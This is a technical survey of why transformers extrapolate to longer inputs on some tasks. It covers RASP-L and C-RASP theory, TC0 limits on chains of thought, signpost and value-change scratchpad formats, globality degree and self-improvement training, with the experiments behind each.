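Transformers can handle inputs longer than those in training on some tasks but not others. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained small models from scratch to count from one number to another, so the prompt "2, 5" should produce 2, 3, 4, 5. A model trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens counted almost perfectly over sequences of 100. Models with the same architecture, trained on parity without written steps, did no better than guessing on strings five bits longer than the longest in training.

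Since the architecture was the same, the explanation probably lies in the tasks. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer tends to extrapolate when a short program can solve the task using only operations that a transformer can easily implement.

### Short programs for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced a programming language called RASP in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A line of a RASP program can apply the same operation to every token separately, or imitate attention by selecting the earlier positions that meet some condition and averaging their values. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat an operation as often as a long input would require.

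RASP also includes programs that a transformer could run with the right weights but is unlikely to learn in training. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a restricted version, RASP-L (L for "learnable"). RASP-L programs use only small integers. They can check which of two positions comes first, or move to the next or previous position, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving one to find the middle of the input. Positional encodings that support such arithmetic for 20 positions may not support it for 50.

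The conjecture has three conditions. A single setting of the weights must solve the task at every length, and a short RASP-L program must express that solution. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on the idea that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. Zhou and colleagues offer this as a way to predict behaviour and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

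Counting meets the conditions. The program reads the two endpoints from the prompt, writes the first one, and then keeps adding one to the last number written until it reaches the second. None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. The endpoints in training ranged from 0 to 155, so training covered all the numbers and only the length of the run was new. When every training sequence had the same length, the models did not extrapolate at all. Zhao and colleagues found the same with their strings of exactly four letters.

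No such program computes parity without written steps. One forward pass can't work through a long string bit by bit. A program could count the ones instead, but on longer inputs it would have to handle totals larger than any in training, and the models Anil and colleagues tested failed at this.

A short program can compute parity if the format changes. Zhou and colleagues put a label before each bit, so that 00110 becomes a0 b0 c1 d1 e0. The chain for this input is "+ c − d +", where + means an even number of 1s so far and − means an odd number. To continue the chain, the model finds the next 1 after the last label it wrote, copies that bit's label and flips the sign. Some models trained on strings of up to 30 bits got every 50-bit test string right, as did all models trained on up to 40 bits.

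Anil and colleagues used scratchpads without labels, and their models could not find the right bit in a longer string. The success with labels supports the idea that numbering the coin flips helped LaMDA extrapolate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the new chain also skips the zeros.

A scratchpad can also make a task harder. Zhou and colleagues trained models to name the most frequent symbol in a sequence drawn from an alphabet of 52, a task with a short RASP-L program. Even models trained on sequences of no more than 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% on sequences of 60. Adding a scratchpad that looks natural to people but has no short RASP-L program lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

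Addition shows the effect of varied training data. When a model writes a sum from left to right, its first digit can depend on a carry that starts at the far right, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. When it writes the sum in reverse, each digit depends only on the two digits being added and the carry from the previous position. With labelled digits, reversed addition extrapolated to 50-digit problems with the longest possible carries, while addition in the usual order failed on them. The usual order also has a RASP-L program, though a longer one, and when Zhou and colleagues balanced the training examples to include many long carries, models extrapolated in that order too.

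The shortest program depends on the architecture. In another experiment, a transformer had to determine whether all 20 bits of an input were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a rule that ignored them would have fit the data. The model still classified every test input correctly when those five bits included a 0. A single attention operation can search the whole input for a 0, and ignoring five positions would require a longer program.

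The conjecture doesn't predict how far a model will generalize beyond its training range. Finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable, and RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so a researcher who fails to find a short program for a task can't prove that none exists.

### A language based on counting

C-RASP, short for Counting RASP, is a language from Yang and Chiang (2024) that is precise enough for such proofs. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far satisfy some condition. It can add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, it can decide whether a string contains more a's than b's with one comparison. An extended version can also refer to tokens a fixed distance back, such as the previous one, and to positions that repeat at a fixed interval.

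Attention can compare two counts by averaging, since comparing two proportions of the same text amounts to comparing the counts. A C-RASP program that must answer in one forward pass can test whether an input has exactly 14 ones, or more ones than zeros. No fixed program of this kind can compute parity, which requires testing whether an arbitrarily large count is even.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) defined an idealized learner and proved that it eventually extrapolates on every task that has a C-RASP program. They also trained ordinary transformers on a range of algorithmic tasks and formal languages, and the theory predicted both the successes and the failures.

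### What the idealized learner does

The learner chooses one transformer for each length $n$, with room for $n$ tokens. It considers only transformers in which the contribution of position depends on the distance between tokens, so moving a problem elsewhere in the context doesn't change how the model solves it. It discards any of these that gives a wrong output on any input of up to $n/2$ tokens. The learner therefore has access to all short inputs and fits them without error, which is far more than ordinary training provides.

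From the set $U_n$ of transformers that remain, the learner picks a simple one. Simplicity means a low value of a regularizer $\mathcal{R}$. If $r_n$ is the largest number that no transformer in $U_n$ scores below, the chosen transformer $T_n$ must satisfy

$$\mathcal{R}(T_n) - r_n \le 1/n.$$

The allowance of $1/n$ is needed because there are infinitely many candidates, and there may be none that scores exactly $r_n$. The regularizer adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention that depends only on position, to discourage accidental attention between tokens that are further apart than any pair in training. Standard training has no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random initialization of a wide network keeps the penalized quantity small.

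The learner "eventually extrapolates" if there is some length $N_0$ such that, for every $n$ above $N_0$, the transformer it picks by checking inputs of up to $n/2$ tokens is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens. The proof also works for ratios other than two.

The proof works by elimination. If one transformer-like solution handles the task at every length, the learner never has to choose a much more complex one, so the regularizer value of its solution stays below a fixed bound. Only finitely many algorithms have a value below that bound. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training range includes that length. After finitely many eliminations, only correct algorithms remain.

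The theorem does not give a value for $N_0$. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no computable bound on the required training length exists for C-RASP in general. It discusses a version of parity in which strings have at most $k$ ones. A C-RASP program can solve this task by listing the even numbers up to $k$, so the theory guarantees extrapolation for every $k$ once the training inputs are long enough. Yet trained transformers fail to extrapolate even at $k = 50$.

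Zetzsche and colleagues attribute this failure to the amount of data required. Their upper bound on the number of training strings is exponential in the size of the program, and the program for limited parity grows with $k$. A program that checks for more than $k$ ones only has to store $k$, which takes about $\log k$ digits, so the bound for that task is polynomial in $k$. In their experiments, models extrapolated much better on tasks with polynomial bounds than on limited parity. An upper bound doesn't prove that limited parity needs that much data, but the results fit this explanation. They also show that a model that would eventually extrapolate can need more data than is practical.

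### The limit on chains of thought

A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determine what the head writes, where it moves and which internal state the machine enters next. Transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete, meaning that for any Turing machine, some setting of the weights simulates it step by step. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) examines how much of this expressive power remains when the model must also learn to extrapolate.

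They extended C-RASP to chains by giving each token in the vocabulary its own condition. At every point in the text, exactly one condition holds, and the program writes the corresponding token. They also adapted the learner of Huang and colleagues to train on all correct partial chains, each consisting of an input and the steps so far, up to a total length of $n$. To extrapolate, the learner must keep writing correct tokens up to some greater length.

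Their negative theorem concerns decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. If a chain of thought in C-RASP with a fixed vocabulary solves such a problem, the problem is in TC0, however long the chain is. Transformers that write no intermediate steps are also limited to TC0. Earlier theoretical work attributed the success of chain of thought to its power to go beyond TC0, but that advantage disappears when the chain must be expressible in C-RASP with a fixed vocabulary.

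The reason is that the conditions use the input only through a fixed number of counts and the last few tokens. The chain's answer depends only on this summary, whatever steps follow. If a program uses three counts on an input of 1,000 bits, each count lies between 0 and 1,000, so apart from the last few tokens the chain can distinguish at most about a billion of the $2^{1000}$ possible inputs. In general, the summary of an input of length $N$ takes on the order of $\log N$ bits, so the number of possible summaries grows only polynomially with $N$.

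A TC0 circuit can therefore compute the counts with its majority gates and look up the answer in a table with one entry for each possible summary. The proof builds this table into the circuit but gives no method for computing it, so the result places the problem in non-uniform TC0, which allows an unrelated circuit for each input length.

Kraus and colleagues derive the corollary that, for any decision problem outside TC0, the idealized learner fails infinitely often under some schedule that increases test length with training length. The proof covers transformers with no positional encoding or with absolute encodings, which assign a vector to each position. Kraus and colleagues expect the same result for rotary encodings and ALiBi, two widely used alternatives, because other researchers have shown how to express these in the extended C-RASP.

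The corollary applies only to a learner that fits every short example perfectly and minimizes a particular regularizer, which ordinary training does not do. Proofs about gradient descent cover much narrower settings. The corollary is also asymptotic, and the test length at which the learner fails may grow extremely fast compared with the training length. A model could therefore always handle chains ten times longer than those in training, or any other fixed multiple, without contradicting it.

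TC0 is also a large class that includes integer multiplication and sorting. Kraus and colleagues give evaluating Boolean formulas and tracking five objects through a series of swaps as examples of problems outside TC0, but it is only conjectured that they lie outside it. Anyone who cites the theorem to explain why a model could not have learned some behaviour would need to show that the behaviour involves such a problem. Membership in TC0 does not guarantee extrapolation either. A TC0 circuit can easily check whether a string is a palindrome, but no chain in C-RASP can, because a few counts do not preserve the order of the symbols.

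### Finding a place and finding the latest value

To simulate a Turing machine in its chain of thought, a model has to return to a particular cell of the tape and determine what it now contains. Both operations are difficult on long inputs.

Returning to a cell is hard for the same reason as copying a string with repeated symbols. If all the symbols in a string differ, a model can copy it by finding the symbol it wrote last and writing whatever followed it in the original. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. The models failed on longer strings made only of a's and b's, where the last symbol written occurs in many places and doesn't show which symbol to copy next.

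Kraus and colleagues remove this obstacle by giving each cell of the input its own marker, called a signpost token. The chain repeats a cell's marker whenever it refers to that cell, so the model can find the cell by matching markers instead of counting positions. The negative theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes a fixed vocabulary, and the number of different markers grows with the input. In training, the markers start from a random point in a long list, so even short examples train the model on markers that it will need for longer inputs.

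Signposts do not solve the second problem. If a cell has changed many times, the chain contains several entries with the same marker. The model needs the most recent one, but counting entries ignores their order. For example, the logs B, C, B and B, B, C contain the same number of each value, but the latest value is B in the first and C in the second.

Value-change encoding records the old value along with the new one. Suppose the cell starts with A and the chain records the changes A→B, B→C and C→B. Let $I_x$ be 1 if the cell started with the value $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $N_{x \to y}$ be the number of recorded changes from $x$ to $y$. Each value then has a balance

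$$B_x = I_x + \sum_{y \ne x} N_{y \to x} - \sum_{y \ne x} N_{x \to y}.$$

A has a balance of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the cell started with A and then changed to another value. B has 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and C has 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The current value is always the only one with a balance of 1, so the model can find it by counting, which extrapolates to longer inputs.

With these two devices, each step of the Turing machine takes four tokens: the machine's state, the marker of the current cell, a separator, and either the change to the cell or a note that it stays the same. At the separator, the state and the marker are at fixed distances back, and the balances give the cell's contents. The state and the contents determine the next rule. If the head moves, the model writes the next or the previous marker in the list.

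Kraus and colleagues prove that every computable function has a chain of this kind on which an idealized learner eventually extrapolates to any test length. The chain's length is proportional to the running time of the machine computing the function plus the input length. The theorem requires an unlimited supply of markers, whereas real models have a fixed vocabulary. But their context window is also fixed, so about half as many markers as the window has tokens would be enough to label any input that fits.

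### A parity chain for 1101

Parity lies in TC0, so it doesn't need signposts, but the scratchpad format still matters. A running-parity scratchpad, which is 1001 for the input 1101, requires the model to locate the next bit at every step. The value-change chain starts with E for even and adds a token only when the parity changes. The program stops writing when it has one more parity token than the input has ones.

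| Parity tokens so far | Ones in the input | What the program does | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Starts with even | E |
| 1 | 3 | Flips the previous token | O |
| 2 | 3 | Flips the previous token | E |
| 3 | 3 | Flips the previous token | O |
| 4 | 3 | Ends the chain | separator |

After the separator, the program copies the last parity token, O for odd, as its answer and stops. It uses only the previous token and whether the number of parity tokens has passed the number of ones, so it never has to find a particular bit. Both are easy to express in C-RASP, and the same comparison works for an input with 300 ones.

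### Experiments with the two formats

Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas on ordinary transformers with about 25 million parameters and absolute positional encodings. They trained one set of models on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. Length means the number of bits for parity, the number of truth values and operators for Boolean formulas, and the number of swaps for the third task, which tracks five objects as they are swapped. They placed each training example at a random offset in the context, so the models had already seen the positions used in longer problems.

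On parity, models with value-change chains extrapolated robustly to inputs twice the training length, while models that wrote the running parity after every bit failed.

For Boolean formulas, the signposts number the parts in the order of evaluation, and each operator also lists the numbers of the parts it combines. The formula "false or not (false and true)" has six parts, numbered 0 to 5. The chain reads "0 false, 1 false, 2 true, 3 false, 4 true, 5 true", and the last value is the answer. The models extrapolated much better with this format than when they wrote only the truth values. However, whoever adds the numbers has already worked out the structure of the formula, which leaves less of the task for the model.

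On the swaps, models with signposts extrapolated to about 51 swaps, 1.7 times the training length. Adding value-change encoding improved the results further. To see what each device contributes, Kraus and colleagues recorded the first error in each failed chain on a variant in which only two kinds of object fill the five places, so the same objects keep recurring. With signposts, models copied the wrong marker or the wrong swap far less often. On longer problems, the main remaining error was a wrong update after a correctly copied swap, and this stayed rare only with value-change encoding. This is good evidence for the theory, since each device reduced the kind of error the theory predicts it should.

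The experiments are limited evidence of how a typical training run would go. Kraus and colleagues trained seven random seeds with each of three settings and reported the best three, chosen by accuracy on a validation set that included problems longer than those in training. The swap models were also difficult to train. When the training length was 50 instead of 30, only one seed with both devices extrapolated on this task. Kraus and colleagues suspect too little training, because accuracy was still rising in later checkpoints.

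They then tried the formats on three open models without further training: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained five worked examples, with ordinary numbers as signposts. On Boolean formulas and swaps of lengths 10 to 30, signposts generally improved accuracy for all three models, and the gains grew with length. Without signposts, the models sometimes scored below random guessing on longer problems because they stopped following the required format.

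The value-change test used short programs that repeatedly assign numbers to variables. The models had to give the final values without writing any steps. They did much better when a comment beside each reassignment gave the old and the new value. This supports the theory less strongly than the swap experiment does, because the comments also repeat the new value and show which lines matter, so the models may have benefited without computing any balance. All three models are also far behind current systems, so their results are weak evidence of how much a recent reasoning model would gain.

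### Other routes to Turing completeness

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, had already obtained Turing-complete chains that can be learned in a way that extrapolates to longer inputs. They kept the vocabulary fixed and changed the positional encoding. Their chains simulate a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and a few counters instead of a tape. At each step it checks which counters are zero and adds or subtracts fixed amounts. Such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can, although it may take much longer.

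The chain names each transition the machine makes. To find a counter's current value, the model counts how often each transition has occurred, multiplies each count by that transition's effect on the counter, and adds the results to the starting value. C-RASP can express all of these steps. For parity, the machine repeatedly subtracts two from the number of ones and accepts if the result reaches zero.

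Without any positional encoding, this method works for every computable problem whose inputs consist of a single repeated symbol. This is consistent with the TC0 limit because such inputs differ only in length, so a non-uniform circuit for length $n$ can store the one correct answer. For inputs with several symbols, the method works when the order of the symbols does not matter, and it fails on palindromes.

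To handle arbitrary inputs, Jiang and colleagues add a fixed relative positional encoding, which depends on a pair of positions and indicates whether a certain digit in the binary form of the later position is 1. The chain of thought first adds dummy tokens until its length, written in binary, encodes where each symbol occurs in the input. The counters can then start from these lengths. This proves the theorem, but the construction is impractical because an input of $m$ symbols requires a text of at least $2^{m+1}$ tokens, which is more than two million for 20 symbols. Kraus and colleagues note that nobody has yet used this encoding to train a language model.

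Jiang and colleagues trained small models to write the traces of counter machines for five tasks, including prime numbers, division and multiplication. They trained the models on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 300. They counted an output as correct only if the whole trace was right.

| Input format | Up to 100 | 101 to 200 | 201 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated symbols, no positional encoding | 99.9–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.7–100% |
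| Binary, with the new encoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, without it | 64.4–95% | 0.02–0.4% | 0% |

The models in the last row were larger than those with the new encoding but had not fully learned the task even at the training lengths, so their failure isn't purely a failure to extrapolate. For the first row, Jiang and colleagues drew the inputs at random, without requiring the symbols to be in the right order. Few of the longer test strings for multiplication, for example, therefore represented a multiplication. These scores show that a model can follow a counter machine's rules on long inputs, but not that it has learned arithmetic.

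Hou, Malach and colleagues proposed a third method in 2024, called Turing Programs. Each step of the chain copies the current tape with a small change, so the method depends on reliable copying. They require that no sequence of $n$ tokens occurs twice, for some fixed $n$, so that the model can find its place by matching the last $n$ tokens. Jiang and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic for very long inputs, and Kraus and colleagues object that it rules out full Turing completeness. A fixed vocabulary of $s$ tokens allows only $s^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens, so any text longer than $s^n + n - 1$ tokens must repeat one. With ten digits and $n = 3$, the limit is 1,002 tokens.

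## Which procedures gradient descent finds

The C-RASP theorems assume an idealized learner that fits every short input without error and then chooses the simplest solution. Gradient descent does neither, so it may never find a procedure that such a learner would choose. Proofs about gradient descent exist only for simplified transformers and artificial tasks, but they concern the training method that developers use.

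### How many tokens a learner must read together

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure of how hard a task is for a transformer that starts from random weights. They call it the globality degree. Let $X$ be an input of $n$ tokens and $Y$ its label, with $D$ their joint distribution. Let $X[S]$ be the tokens at a set $S$ of positions, and $\hat{P}_X$ the histogram of the input, which lists how often each token occurs. The globality degree is the smallest size of $S$ for which

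$$I(X[S], \hat{P}_X; Y) = n^{-O(1)}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the first two quantities reduces uncertainty about the label. This amount must shrink no faster than one over some polynomial in $n$. The globality degree is therefore the smallest number of tokens that, together with the histogram, provide a detectable amount of information about the label.

The definition includes the histogram because a transformer that ignores positions can still compute how often each token occurs by averaging over all tokens. The histogram determines the parity of all the bits, so this task has a low globality degree, while parity over a hidden half of $n$ bits has a degree of $n/2$.

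The main example of Abbe and colleagues is a question about directed graphs. Six arrows join six nodes into either two triangles, such as a→b→c→a and d→e→f→d, or a single ring, such as a→b→c→d→e→f→a. The model sees the arrows in random order and must say whether a path leads from a to d. The histogram doesn't help, because in both cases every node occurs once at the start of an arrow and once at the end. Two arrows don't help either, because a pair such as a→b and b→c is equally likely in both kinds of graph. Three arrows can be enough, since a→b, b→c and c→a form a triangle that leaves out d. The globality degree is therefore at least 3. With $2n$ nodes, in two cycles of length $n$ or one of length $2n$, it is at least $n$.

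Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters to answer this question without written steps. The number of training steps they needed grew roughly exponentially with $n$. The smallest model had learned nothing useful about graphs with 14 or more nodes after 100,000 steps, each on 512 fresh examples.

The difficulty depends on the training distribution as well as on the question. On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 arrows, a model reached about 80% accuracy at judging whether one node leads to another, but it had mostly learned to answer "not connected" when the first node had no outgoing arrow or the second had no incoming one. That rule alone is correct on about 82% of the training distribution. On graphs built from cycles, where the rule is useless, the model did no better than guessing, even for paths of two arrows.

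Training on a mixture of sizes helps more. When the training data combined graphs of 4 to 14 nodes, the model began to learn the 14-node version within 30,000 steps. Easy examples lower the globality degree of the mixture, so a proof that gradient descent can't learn a task from hard examples alone doesn't apply when the training data also include easier ones.

### What Abbe and colleagues prove

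One conjecture is that a polynomial-size transformer with random positional embeddings and attention in both directions can efficiently learn to beat the best constant guess if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. The conjecture excludes some degenerate input distributions.

They prove only the negative half, and only for a variant of the graph task. The graph has $3n$ nodes in $n$ layers of three, with arrows from each layer to the next and from the last back to the first. The nodes form either one cycle or three. Each layer's arrows are equivalent to a shuffle of three objects, and the graph has three cycles exactly when the shuffles, applied in order, return every object to its starting place.

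The proof uses the randomness of the positional embeddings. Because their distribution is the same for every order of the layers, the task is just as hard to learn with the layers in any other order. For most pairs of orders, the correct answers are almost uncorrelated, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever order is the true one, much as it is for parity over a hidden subset. Gradient descent with a polynomial number of steps therefore fails to beat a constant guess by even an inverse polynomial margin.

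The theorem does not cover current language models, because they mask later tokens and use structured positional encodings. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that either feature could let a network learn some functions of higher globality degree. The models in their experiments had causal masks and learned positional encodings and still had trouble, but the experiments used only small graphs.

### Three kinds of scratchpad

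Abbe and colleagues then extend the theorem to agnostic scratchpads, which give the model room to write but no examples of what to write. They score each scratchpad only by the final answer it leads to and average over everything the model might write. Training still fails with a scratchpad of any polynomial length. The scratchpad adds memory and computation, but the gradient contains almost no information about which intermediate steps would help.

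With an educated scratchpad, the training data includes the correct intermediate steps. For each token in the scratchpad, Abbe and colleagues count how many earlier tokens the model must read together to gain information about it, then take the largest count. This number is 2 for running parity. For the graph task, it is 3 if the model writes out the walk from the first node, such as a→b→c→a, until the walk returns to the start or meets the other node. Small transformers learned the graph task easily this way, and they also learned the parity of 200 bits out of 400.

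The learned walk did not extrapolate to more steps. Abbe and colleagues kept every graph at 24 nodes and changed only the number of steps. The walk always took 6 steps in training, because the second node was 6 arrows away or the first node lay in a cycle of 6, and 12 steps in the tests. The model was perfect on the training distribution but failed at 12 steps. Zhao and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in models trained on chains of one fixed length.

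An inductive scratchpad is also supervised, but it restricts what the model can read. It suits tasks in which each state follows from the question $Q$ and the previous state by the same rule $g$:

$$s[1] = g(Q, \varnothing), \qquad s[k] = g(Q, s[k-1]).$$

On the graph task, the state is just the current node. With this format, a model trained only on walks of 6 steps could also complete walks of 12.

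### How training enforces the induction

In an ordinary scratchpad, the model can attend to every earlier state, and each state has a later position than the one before. A rule such as "stop after the sixth node" fits the training data and is easy to learn. The inductive format removes the information required to apply this rule.

Training can restrict the model to the question and the previous state when it computes each new state. One way is to split each demonstration into separate examples, each containing the question, one state and the next state, and to compute the loss only on the next state. Another is to keep the demonstration whole but mask attention so that each new state depends only on those two inputs, and restart the positions so that every state appears to come directly after the question. When the model later writes its own chain, the software hides older states and resets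 positions in the same way, so the input at step 12 has the same format as at step 2. Each state must contain enough information to determine when to stop.

One of their formats for addition also removes the need to find the right digits. Each number begins with random letters and a marker, shown here as a slash. At every step, both numbers rotate one place to the right, so the next two digits to add are always at the end. The states for 46 + 98 are as follows.

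| State | First number | Second number | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fs/46 | ih/98 | /kckn | 0 |
| 1 | 6fs/4 | 8ih/9 | 4/kck | 1 |
| 2 | 46fs/ | 98ih/ | 44/kc | 1 |

The model first adds 6 and 8, writes 4 and carries 1. It then adds 4, 9 and the carry, and again writes 4 and carries 1. Both markers have now reached the end, so the model writes the last carry and gets 144.

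With this format, models trained on numbers of up to 4 digits generalized to 26 digits in the median of ten runs. Models using a more natural format, which places the digits among random blanks and records their positions in each state, generalized from 10 digits to 18. With a similar format for parity, models generalized from 30 bits to between 50 and 55, depending on the run. The recorded positions serve much the same purpose as signposts.

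These gains are partly due to the input format. The models use a learned vector for each input position, so Abbe and colleagues padded every input to a fixed width, with room for 60 bits or 30 digits. A 26-digit sum has more digits and takes more reasoning steps than the training sums, but it occupies no new input positions. Someone also has to know in advance what a state must contain, because the model can't look back at an earlier state for missing information. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on many inductive tasks might switch into this mode on new ones, but they left that for later work.

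### Steps that need only a bounded context

An inductive scratchpad hides old states, but the question and the current state can still be long. Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, give a condition called $(n, r)$-consistency that limits how much text each step has to use. It must be possible to determine each token of the next step from at most $n$ intervals of $r$ consecutive tokens in the current step, regardless of where those intervals appear. The same intervals must also never require different tokens in different problems.

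Addition in its usual layout fails this test because the same local context can require different next digits. Suppose a model has added the last digits of 123 + 567, written 0 and carried 1. The next digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. A natural context for that digit consists of the intervals 123 and 567 and the one around the carry. At the same stage, 12342 + 45678 contains all three intervals, but its next digit is 2, since 4 + 7 + 1 = 12.

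Xiao and Liu solve this by adding a second line of tags, one under each of the two digits to add next and a third where the result goes. The tags are part of the intervals. In 12342 + 45678 they are under the 4 and the 7, so the tagged intervals of the first problem no longer occur in the second. This layout makes addition (3, 3)-consistent.

With a fixed set of $v$ symbols, there are at most $v^9$ contexts made of three intervals of three symbols each, however long the numbers are. If the short training problems include all of these contexts, they cover everything a model needs for long problems. Xiao and Liu prove that some transformer, with a mask that follows the condition, then solves problems of every length, but they don't prove that gradient descent finds it. In their experiments, transformers trained on formats that meet the condition extrapolated to all the lengths tested on parity,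 addition, multiplication, division and general arithmetic expressions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they don't claim that every problem has a format that meets it.

### State tracking with one layer

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) proves that gradient descent finds a rule that extrapolates on a state-tracking task. Each problem lists instructions such as $x_1 = g_1(x_0)$ and $x_2 = g_2(x_1)$, followed by the value of $x_0$. The chain of thought then gives the value of each variable in turn. To compute each new value, the model has to find the latest variable's value and the instruction that applies to that variable, then apply the operation.

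The transformer has one layer and no positional encoding. Attention retrieves the two clauses by matching variable names, and the feed-forward network, which transforms each vector separately, learns to apply the operation. The feed-forward network first learns from one-step problems, and the attention then learns from two-step problems while the other weights stay fixed.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix, only the two that can match variable names are trainable, so the network doesn't have to learn that names matter. No variable appears twice in the chain, the model's outputs have an upper limit, and gradient descent uses the exact average loss over all possible problems. The result also holds only in the limit of a large vocabulary.

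How far the model extrapolates depends on how the operations act on the states. Consider a clock with six hours, on which each operation moves the hand forward by a certain number of hours. Exactly one operation leads from any given hour to any other. For operations like these, which mathematicians call simply transitive, training on problems of one and two steps gives

$$\mathrm{Acc}_L \ge 1 - \frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(d)} \quad \text{for every } L \le O(d^{c^*}),$$

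where $L$ is the number of steps, $d$ is the size of the vocabulary and $c^*$ is some constant between 0 and 1. Accuracy here is the average over single steps, each with correct earlier steps in the context.

The operations can also be all the permutations of five places, with the position of one object as the state. Many permutations then lead from one state to another. For this case, Huang, Wen and colleagues prove only that a model trained up to a given length also solves problems twice as long, not that it fails beyond that. The difference comes from the choice of state as well as the operations. If the state were the order of all five objects, exactly one permutation would lead from any state to any other.

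Composing permutations of five elements is the standard example of a task outside TC0, if the usual conjecture holds. Huang, Wen and colleagues say they give the first proof that gradient descent can train a transformer on such a task. Their result doesn't conflict with the TC0 limit of Kraus and colleagues, because that limit assumes a fixed vocabulary, while the new proof lets the number of variable names grow with the problem. The model can use these names to find where to look next.

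### Why attention limits the length

The feed-forward network receives only what attention retrieves, so the length of the problem affects it only through retrieval errors. In longer problems, attention is spread over more clauses. Suppose that on the last step of a two-step problem, a model puts 1% of its attention on the two irrelevant clauses, and that each irrelevant clause keeps the same weight relative to the relevant ones as the problem grows. On the last step of a 160-step problem, the 318 irrelevant clauses would take about 62% of the attention. If the two clauses in the shorter problem had taken only 0.01%, the 318 would take about 1.6%.

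In the simply transitive case, Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that training reduces this leakage to order $d^{-c^*}$, which is why the model tolerates about $d^{c^*}$ steps. For permutations, they prove only that it falls to a constant below 0.01.

They attribute the difference to instructions that give the right result by luck. Of the 120 permutations of five places, 24 move an object from the first place to the third. A model that attends to the wrong one of these still gets the right answer, so the loss can approach zero before attention is precise. This can't be the whole explanation, because lucky mistakes are about as common in both tasks. A random permutation gives the right result one time in five, and a random operation on the six-hour clock does so one time in six. In the proof, the trained network also weights the operation and the current state equally on the clock but unequally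 for permutations, and the unequal weights make it harder to keep attention balanced between the two clauses.

The experiments trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads on problems of exactly 5 steps, then tested it on problems where it had to build on its own earlier steps. It was nearly perfect on the clock task at up to 160 steps, but its accuracy on permutations fell at much shorter lengths. At 10 and 20 steps, its attention to the correct instruction weakened towards the end of the chain, as the theory predicts. Attention to the latest value showed the opposite pattern and was steadier for permutations than for the clock. Huang, Wen and colleagues therefore suspect that finding the instruction is the critical part. However, the clock task has 6 operations and the permutation task has 120, which may account for some of the gap.

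### Training on longer solutions of the model's own

A model that can solve problems somewhat longer than those it trained on can produce training data for the next length. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that this works for permutations. At each stage, the current model writes chains for problems twice as long as its last training problems, always choosing the most likely answer, then trains on them. After a number of stages proportional to $\log d$, the model solves problems of every length that the supply of variable names allows. Nobody provides correct answers after the first stage. In their experiment, models trained on permutation problems of 5, then 10, 20 and 40 steps were nearly perfect at up to 160 steps, like the clock model.

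The proof works because each model already solves the doubled length almost perfectly, so its chains contain almost no errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) study tasks without this guarantee. They trained a six-layer, 14-million-parameter transformer with no positional encoding, then had it label slightly harder problems in each round.

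For addition with the digits in reverse order, the first training set contained 2 million correct examples with up to 16 digits. Each later round added 50,000 sums one digit longer, answered by the model itself, and the model trained on the old and new data together. The model stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits. On copying strings of digits, the same method extended the model's range from 10 digits to more than 120 after about 100 rounds. The method worked on both tasks without any check on the model's answers.

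Multiplication and finding paths through mazes did not work this way. The model's mistakes entered the next round's training set and accumulated. Lee and colleagues prevented this by filtering the model's solutions by length and taking a majority vote, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers. They also had to raise the difficulty gradually. For several tasks, pretrained models improved faster than models trained from scratch.

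Reverse addition and copying need no separate reasoning steps, so success on them shows less about long reasoning than the chains of Huang, Wen and colleagues do. But both studies make it harder to infer a model's limits from the length of the demonstrations people gave it. The final models had trained on the longer problems using answers that no person or program had supplied, though someone still had to supply the longer questions and decide how fast to increase their length.

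### Who supplies the steps

Each of these successes starts from correct demonstrations, and most also depend on a format designed for the task. Abbe and colleagues point out that supervision is useful mainly when the training data already include explanations, as a textbook does, or when the steps take a lot of computation, since otherwise the developer could fill in the scratchpad.

When no one knows the right steps, the developer can still reward correct final answers. This is close to the agnostic scratchpad, for which Abbe and colleagues prove that training fails on their graph task. However, their theorem assumes random initial weights, so it gives no reason to expect rewards to fail with a pretrained model. Such a model may already write a correct chain in one attempt out of a thousand, and rewards can make those chains more likely, though they can't strengthen a procedure that the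 model never writes.

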